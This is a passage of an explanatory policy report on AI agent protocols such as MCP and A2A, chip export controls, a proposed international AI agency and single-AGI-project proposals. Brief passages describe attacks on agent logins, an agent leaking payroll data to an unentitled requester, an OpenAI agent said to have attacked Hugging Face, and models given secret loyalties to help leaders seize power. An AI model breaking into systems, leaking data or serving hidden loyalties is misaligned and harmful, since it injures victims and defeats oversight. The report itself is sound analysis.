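A country that trains its own model still has to connect it to email, databases and payment systems that other organisations run. Any AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, needs such connections. Since 2024 companies have developed shared protocols, or common rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools and with each other. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Companies adopt it because others do, which makes it a focal standard, but some of the services built around it could become chokepoints.

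### Why agents need a shared protocol

Suppose there are 50 AI assistants and 1,000 tools, such as calendars, search engines and company databases. If every assistant needs its own connection to every tool, developers must write 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 connections. With a shared protocol, developers implement it once for each assistant and each tool, or 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 times. A new tool then works with all 50 assistants immediately.

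Most of this saving would remain even if no single protocol became dominant. If there were two protocols and everyone supported both, developers would need 2,100 implementations. Five protocols would take 5,250, still about a tenth of the original number. A few competing standards would therefore be inconvenient but tolerable, which limits what those who control any one of them can demand of its users.

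The comparison also assumes that connections take a lot of work to write, and AI has made them much easier. A capable agent can often read a tool's documentation and write the code itself. But both sides still have to agree on how the agent logs in, what it is allowed to do and how the tool will notify it of changes.

### One request from start to finish

MCP has three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The server is a program that offers tools, for example a search of a university archive. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server.

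Suppose a researcher has connected a chatbot to the archive and asks it for articles about otters:

1. The client and server establish what each can do. The client states its name, its capabilities and the version of MCP it uses, and can ask the server for the same information.
2. The client asks for a list of tools. The server replies with their names, what they do and what input they need, and the host passes this to the model.
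3. The model chooses the search tool. The host may ask the researcher for approval, and the client then sends the server the tool's name and the word "otters".
4. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the model uses in its answer. If the server needs a missing detail or a confirmation, it asks for it, and the client repeats the request with the reply attached.

Step 1 used to be a separate handshake that opened a continuing session. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that this suited the original design, in which one application talked to a server on the same computer. It was awkward for large online services, where a user's next request may reach a different machine. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 version dropped the handshake, and each request now carries the information the handshake used to supply.

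A private archive also has to identify who is making each request. MCP uses OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. The researcher logs in with an authorisation service, which gives the client a token (a temporary digital pass) to send with each request, so the chatbot never needs the researcher's password. The July version also requires clients to check which service answered the login request, because an attacker could otherwise trick a client into sending one service's login code to another.

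These connections are riskier than traditional ones, in which a developer registers an application with a service in advance. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) notes that MCP has to connect clients and servers that have never dealt with each other, and that attackers can trick users into granting access. A server can label a tool "read-only", but the protocol does not prove that the label is true.

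### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced their support the following spring, while Anthropic, their competitor, still owned it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, which each contributed a project too.

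The foundation's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of the specification, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the move told users that little would change. Companies that want a say in the foundation pay for it, at rates published by the Agentic AI Foundation:

| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Influence |
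|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Nominations to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight Platinum places (Linux Foundation, 2025). Each also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. Five of the eight also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, counting Amazon's membership for Amazon Web Services, so these companies discuss both safety and agent standards with each other, in separate bodies.

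The day after the Agentic AI Foundation launched, the web developer Melvin Carvalho said it looked like "a pay for access model" (quoted in Cornejo's *Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025, a message to a web-standards mailing list). That is a fair description of the board, but the dues do not buy votes on MCP itself.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and companies have no reserved seats. Core Maintainers, who include employees of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, vote on changes. The two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers.

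The Model Context Protocol's original governance proposal called for individual membership to "prevent capture by any single organization". Anthropic has since given the protocol away, but the two Lead Maintainers who have the final say over it, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. Delimarsky had already joined the company when he was promoted in April (Model Context Protocol maintainer update, 2026). Only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules, and each amendment then needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Other firms can therefore block a change in who holds power but cannot propose one.

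The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* let anyone propose a technical change, but the author normally needs a working group to sponsor the proposal and must build a working prototype. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. An accepted proposal becomes final once the author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. If the change affects how the software behaves, someone must also supply a test other developers can use to check their versions. An author whose proposal fails may revise it or write a competing one, but cannot appeal to anyone outside the project.

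So far the maintainers have accepted ideas from Anthropic's competitors. MCP's first official extension, which lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, came out in January 2026. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, says OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, building on OpenAI's software and a community project.

The July version better illustrates the maintainers' power. It removed sessions, so developers whose servers relied on them had to rewrite part of their code. The maintainers give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature they have marked for retirement. Developers can keep using an old version after that, but only while the big hosts still support it.

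### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. An AI travel agent that needs a visa checked can read a visa agent's card and send it the job. It can then follow the job's status, such as in progress, finished or waiting for more information. It sees the results but not the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

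MCP and A2A remain separate specifications with separate maintainers, but a single board at the Agentic AI Foundation now decides how to fund both. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in 2025. A2A's designers finalised version 1.0 in March 2026, and the project joined the foundation on 17 August, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. By autumn the foundation's *Projects* page listed ten projects, including software that routes agents' traffic and a format for packaging their skills.

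In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud company Eon report that A2A does not pass on the identity of the person who made the original request, though they would choose it again. This gap matters to any organisation with confidential data. For example, a junior employee might ask an office assistant about salaries, and the assistant might then ask a payroll agent. If the payroll agent sees only that a trusted assistant is asking, it may reveal figures that the employee has no right to see.

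### Payment and identity protocols

Buying something raises the same problem with money at stake, because the shop and the bank both want proof that the customer agreed. Several companies have written protocols for this:

| Protocol | Purpose | Started by |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Lets a shop sell through an AI assistant | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Records a customer's signed permission, such as "buy these shoes if they cost under $100" | Google, September 2025 |
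| x402 | Lets software pay for a web page or service automatically, often in digital currency | Coinbase, May 2025 |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sets out how a person's agent deals with businesses | Meta, Sierra and others, October 2026 |

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised shops not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one. That seems right, since the protocols do partly different jobs and a large shop can support several. The number of protocols is still growing. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the developers of the October standard. Japan's クラウド Watch, in *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026), asked whether it could become the leading standard among many. A Shopify executive had joined the Agentic AI Foundation's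 board in January, so membership of the foundation evidently does not stop a company from helping to build a standard elsewhere.

*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make agent payment protocols work together. On 23 November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) described rival AI companies working on common protocols for communication between agents. The card networks have a strong position in these efforts because shops that take cards need the networks whichever protocol an agent uses.

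Standards for agent identity are less settled. Trent (2026) argues in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that companies have largely agreed on how agents connect, but not on how to establish whose authority an agent is using once a request has passed through several systems. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation adopted as a project on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations, could provide part of the answer. It ties an agent's name to an internet domain and uses the certificates that websites already have, so others can check which organisation is behind the agent, but it does not prove which person gave the agent its instructions.

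### How widely companies use MCP and A2A

In December 2025 MCP's maintainers reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (ready-made code for building clients and servers) and 10,000 active servers. In July 2026 they put monthly downloads at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

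Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same package each time they rebuild a program. The list of products that support MCP is stronger evidence of adoption. It includes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, so a tool maker can reach most of the leading assistants with one implementation. Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, said in July that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

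A2A has wide backing, but there is less evidence that companies use it. The A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims more than 150 supporting organisations and built-in support from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. In November, Rijo counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. Endorsing a standard takes almost no effort, but few companies yet need their agents to delegate work to other companies' agents.

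The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 member organisations in February to 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The new members included national laboratories and government agencies.

### Official standards bodies

Companies wrote these protocols, and official bodies have since worked mostly on related issues. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through CAISI, its centre that also tests frontier models. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research into agents' security and identity. Another NIST centre proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and limit what they may do. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but it can become hard to avoid if federal agencies require their suppliers to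 follow it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has direct influence on MCP through the IETF standards that MCP uses, including OAuth and the check on login services that MCP added in July. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a community group is discussing agent protocols, although such groups do not issue official W3C standards. The joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC has concentrated on vocabulary, management and risk.

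China has its own alternative, the Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that lets agents prove their identity without a central registry. Its developers have also taken part in the W3C group. But Chinese companies also support the American-led protocols. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent added support for MCP in 2025, and Huawei is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation. Chinese and American agents can therefore still use the same tools, even though the two countries restrict each other's access to chips and some AI technology.

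### Where central control could form

MCP's maintainers decide the format of messages but not who may send them, and a developer needs no permission to run a server. Control over who can take part is more likely to come from four other sources.

Registries help agents find tools and each other. MCP has an official registry, but companies can run their own. Rijo notes that A2A does not define a standard interface for registries. A registry's operator has little power while people can still connect by typing in an address. The operator would have more power if the main assistants connected only to listed tools and agents.

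An extension described on the Model Context Protocol blog lets employers centrally control, through the company's login provider, which servers each employee's AI assistant may reach. This is sensible for a bank, but if shops and websites generally required credentials from a few providers, losing a credential could shut an agent out of much of the internet. AI companies already check the identity of customers for their most dangerous models, and could extend these checks to agents.

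Certification is weak so far. MCP's conformance tests check whether software follows the protocol, but not whether a tool is safe or its owner is honest. If insurers or governments began to require a safety certificate, its issuer would have far more power than the people who write the tests today.

Default settings in the leading assistants are probably the strongest control. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host application manages connection permissions and enforces consent rules, so OpenAI can decide which tools appear in ChatGPT's menu, which need extra approval and how alarming the warnings look. A tool one click away will get many more users than one that requires changing the settings, even though both follow the protocol.

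The web has worked this way for years. A certificate authority vouches for a website's identity, and anyone can set one up, but its certificates are useless unless browsers trust them. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after repeated compliance failures. Seven months later Entrust agreed to sell its website certificate business to a competitor. The domain name system has a different weak point, because a single company operates each top-level domain. Verisign, an American company, runs .com, and US courts have ordered it to hand over domain names. An agent with a .com identity under the Agent Name Service could lose that identity through a court order.

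None of these controls would do much against an agent that breaks in. For example, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face did not need the victim's list of approved tools.

### Whether openness prevents capture

MCP's licence is meant to protect users if the maintainers abuse their position, by letting anyone copy the specification, change it and publish the result. This protection has worked for other software. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, restricted its licence. Within days the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a free copy backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis offered an open-source licence again the following year.

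A protocol is harder to leave than a database. A company can replace Redis on its own, but a copy of MCP is useful only if others adopt it too. Suppose five of the 50 assistants in the example switch to a copy. A tool maker that supports only the copy loses the other 45. If it supports both versions, it pays for a second implementation that brings no new customers as long as those five assistants still accept the original.

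The threat to leave is therefore credible mainly when it comes from companies with popular assistants. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could give a copy of MCP an enormous number of users as soon as they adopted it, so Anthropic's two Lead Maintainers have a strong reason not to use their veto against these companies. A start-up with one tool has the same legal right to copy MCP but almost no bargaining power.

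The licence also covers only the specification and its code. If OpenAI left a competitor's tool out of ChatGPT's menu, a copy of MCP would not help the developer, who would have to persuade OpenAI to include the tool or find customers on another assistant.

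## Chip export licences and an international agency built on them

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the US government has used this scarcity to limit which countries can train and run frontier models by requiring licences for chip exports. Some researchers propose building on these licences with an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. A country would need the new agency's approval before it could import the chips.

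### Why chips could be a chokepoint

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, gets its most advanced machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the specialised items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

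Shipping, powering and cooling enough chips for frontier training is hard to do unnoticed. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and experts estimate that a frontier model could take millions by 2030. These chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without affecting phones or cars. Stockpiling would get around the controls only briefly because each new generation of chips is much faster than the last.

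### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues chip export licences. Exporters need one to send chips above set performance levels to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to much of the Middle East and Central Asia. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sold there would end up in China. In those five countries, sales to buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

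In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case review for export to China. The faster Blackwell chips do not qualify. A seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, and exports must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through the United States for independent testing, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

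In the Gulf, too, the Commerce Department has already required individual companies to accept oversight in exchange for chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence anywhere in the world if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 manages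 about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company can therefore rent a few hundred H100s at one site, but nothing close to what frontier training takes.

Because the rule attaches the duty to the chip and not to the rental, it is on firmer legal ground than the June letter about Anthropic's models, where no chip or other physical item changed hands. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Even if an owner in Malaysia does not fear an American court, it needs the next generation of chips, which those restrictions could block.

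BIS does not always make these decisions itself. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A company refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act rules out most ordinary court review.

### Checking where the chips are

Congress may soon require location checks on chips. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It contains three chip bills and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The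 Match Act is meant to align allies' limits on chipmaking machines with American ones, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options, which are inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip.

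A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delays.

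The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" inspections. A dishonest owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also arrive at short notice.

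### How well the controls have worked

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That would be about a million chips if each used as much power as an H100, which needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling.

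The cases that reach court are small by comparison. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. House Democrats have asked for records on a possible diversion case involving the Singapore company Megaspeed because they suspect officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

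China's own production is easier to estimate. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In another Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

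Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and estimated the site's power capacity by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of about 113,000 working chips, equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence range 36,000 to 141,000). If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has 3% to 12% of that site's capacity.

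One pair of sites is weak evidence about whole countries, because China could have many medium-sized data centres. But the same study estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s.

If SemiAnalysis is right, diverted Nvidia chips have given China more computing power than all those 910Cs. The controls would then have let many chips through and still left China far behind. Exports licensed by the US government could matter even more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

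### Belfield's four institutions

The American controls mainly deny chips to rivals. Belfield, in a paper written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, wants to use the same power to reward safe development:

| Institution | What it would verify | What joining brings |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation based on training compute | Whether developers report large training runs, assess the risks and protect the weights | Companies that comply may buy chips in large numbers |
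| International AI Agency | Whether each country's rules meet common standards and companies follow them | Certification, and a share in the benefits of frontier AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Where advanced chips are and who holds them | Certified countries may import them |
| Allied public-private partnership | What happens in training runs at shared facilities | A place in the leading project, with priority for new chips |

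The first step is domestic regulation. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would notify its government, and later might need an outside assessor or regulator to approve the plan. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip busy with other work would respond late, so the auditor would learn that it was in use but not what it was computing. Regulators could eventually also hold back a finished model until it passed independent tests.

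The international agency would check that governments enforce such rules. It could begin by comparing what companies promised with what they published, then add remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Like its nuclear model, the agency would also promote the technology, for example by helping members with training and computing power.

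Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would refuse large shipments to any country the agency had not certified, and would resume them once that country complied. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and the last recorded holder would be held responsible for a missing chip. Later chips could require a regularly renewed digital permit and slow down or stop without it.

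The partnership would move frontier training by the United States, its allies and leading companies into shared, well-guarded facilities. Members could monitor the work from inside, which is a stronger check than occasional inspections.

The closest thing to the chips agreement so far was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted the world into tiers and made large chip purchases by many countries conditional on security standards. Companies and allied governments protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including its controls on model weights. The episode shows that even friendly countries can object to such conditions, though they might accept them more readily from an agency they helped to run than from the United States.

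### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield's proposed agency and chips agreement would work together as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites, and the 1968 treaty lets its members export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

Inspectors can count chips at least as easily as they can weigh uranium, and they need to check only a sample. If an owner has secretly moved 1% of the chips in a data centre, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But inspectors need access to the data centre. Epoch AI's high estimate for Horinger is nearly four times its low estimate, so satellite monitoring could easily miss tens of thousands of smuggled chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and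 Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ 15-fold.

The chips' use is much easier to hide. Fuel for most power reactors needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, whereas the same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere before inspectors arrive, although running it for many users still takes a lot of chips. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same from year to year, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling.

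Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb in secret while the IAEA checked the sites it had declared, and the agency learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agency would need such powers from the start, because a developer could spread a training run over several smaller data centres.

The hardest part is getting countries to let inspectors in. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American companies might also resist, as the US pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield expects China to stay out, at least at first, partly because of the chip controls.

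The most likely members are countries that buy many chips but have no leading AI developers, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia. They have the most to gain from reliable imports and few secrets to protect. Their membership would still be useful because Chinese companies rent computing power there. Such an agency would do roughly what the November rule does, but its members would have a say in the standards.

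### How long the leverage would last

Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips. This is already happening to some extent, since Moonshot built Kimi K3 after almost four years of export controls. One reply is that better methods also help the companies with the most chips extend their lead. Another is that developers need chips to run models as well as to train them, especially if they want thousands of agents working at once. These replies support controls that aim to limit how much AI a rival can use. They are weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability, because a single model with that capability, trained on few chips, would defeat that aim.

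Export controls also give China a reason to build its own chips. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX reports that its newest chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

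The evidence suggests that China will take years to catch up in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

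But an agency may take too long to set up. The IAEA agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An AI agency that took as long would be ready around 2040, and by then China might well be selling advanced chips to any country that had failed certification. Belfield's plan therefore depends on governments moving much faster than they did with nuclear energy, or on starting with the controls that already exist.

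The last objection is that the United States would hold most of the power. In under two years it announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, opened H200 sales to China, and then imposed licences on five countries that had not needed them. A government that let inspectors into its data centres in return for chips would want assurance that the next US president could not change the terms. In July, China's government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

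Belfield replies that the controls already affect the whole world and have support from both American parties, so they will probably continue anyway. An agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access. This would be an advantage only if Washington gave up the right to refuse chips to a country the agency has certified. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could demand this in return for their cooperation, since the United States cannot make the chips without them. The Match Act would instead push them to adopt American limits as their own.

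## Proposals for a single AGI project

Belfield's plan for chip licences includes a partnership that would move the frontier training of the United States and its allies into shared facilities. Other proposals centre on a single organisation that would develop AGI on behalf of a country, an alliance or the world. In the strictest versions, nobody else could legally develop it. None of these projects exists, so the case for each rests on argument and on comparisons with nuclear weapons, satellites and particle physics.

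### Seven models for an international body

Developing AI jointly is only one of the jobs an international body could do. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models:

| Model | What the body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establishes the facts about AI and its risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
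| Political consensus | Gives governments a forum for agreeing on norms | G20 |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement | Inspects, licenses or bans dangerous activities | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Emergency response | Warns of crises and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pools countries' money and scientists | CERN, the particle physics laboratory |
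| Sharing benefits | Gives poorer countries access to the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

Most proposals for joint research would not centralise AGI development. A shared laboratory for climate models or AI safety, for example, would leave companies free to train any model they liked. A few proposals add enforcement, so that only the joint project may do the most dangerous work. They follow the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to give an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

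The Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a recent example. It would run the world's only advanced AI facility and share its breakthroughs once it had shown them to be safe. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from training models above a compute threshold. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

Maas and Villalobos found few sustained criticisms of joint research. One is that a shared safety laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Another is that researchers disagree about what it would mean to make AI safe, whereas the Manhattan Project had the single clear goal of building an atomic bomb. The second criticism is a better argument against a crash programme on safety than against a project to build AGI, since developers already know many ways to make models more capable.

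### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper examines what would change if a single project replaced the competing Western ones, which are nearly all American.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams within the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

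The events of 2026 weaken this part of Hadshar and Davidson's argument. Senior staff at several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the White House rejected calls for regulation. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that one way they could be wrong is if, without a central project, there is no regulation good enough to reduce racing.

The effect of merging American projects on the race with China depends on how China responds. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead. If the merger brings American AGI forward by 6 months and China does nothing, the lead grows to 18 months, and the project has time for a longer pause for safety work. But if China merges its own projects in response and gains 8 months, the lead shrinks to 10. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer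 lead, a project that politicians founded to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up its AI development. It could do this by merging its laboratories, which still compete with each other, but it has far fewer advanced chips, and merging would not give it more. China might therefore respond more by stealing American model weights than by training faster.

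The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might start earlier and try harder. A very large project could even have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

If several companies developed AGI separately, each would need much better security than a single project to keep the overall risk of theft the same, unless attackers made less effort against them. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service has a 40% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it attacks three companies instead, with an independent chance *p* of success at each, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. To keep that at 40%, *p* must be about 16%. Hadshar and Davidson believe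 the US government could provide or require strong enough security at several companies, but say they are not experts on this.

They are most worried about concentration of power. A single project would have the most capable models and no competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would, since there is only one president. Its leaders could more easily give the models secret loyalties (hidden tendencies to serve a small group) and use them to seize power.

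Rules could limit these dangers, for example by making the project sell access or forbidding it to lobby politicians. But a powerful enough project could ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive. This is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge centralisation harmful. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

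### Replies in favour of one project

A strong argument for a single project is that every separate attempt to build AGI is another chance of disaster. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. The risk would be higher with five projects even if they were not racing.

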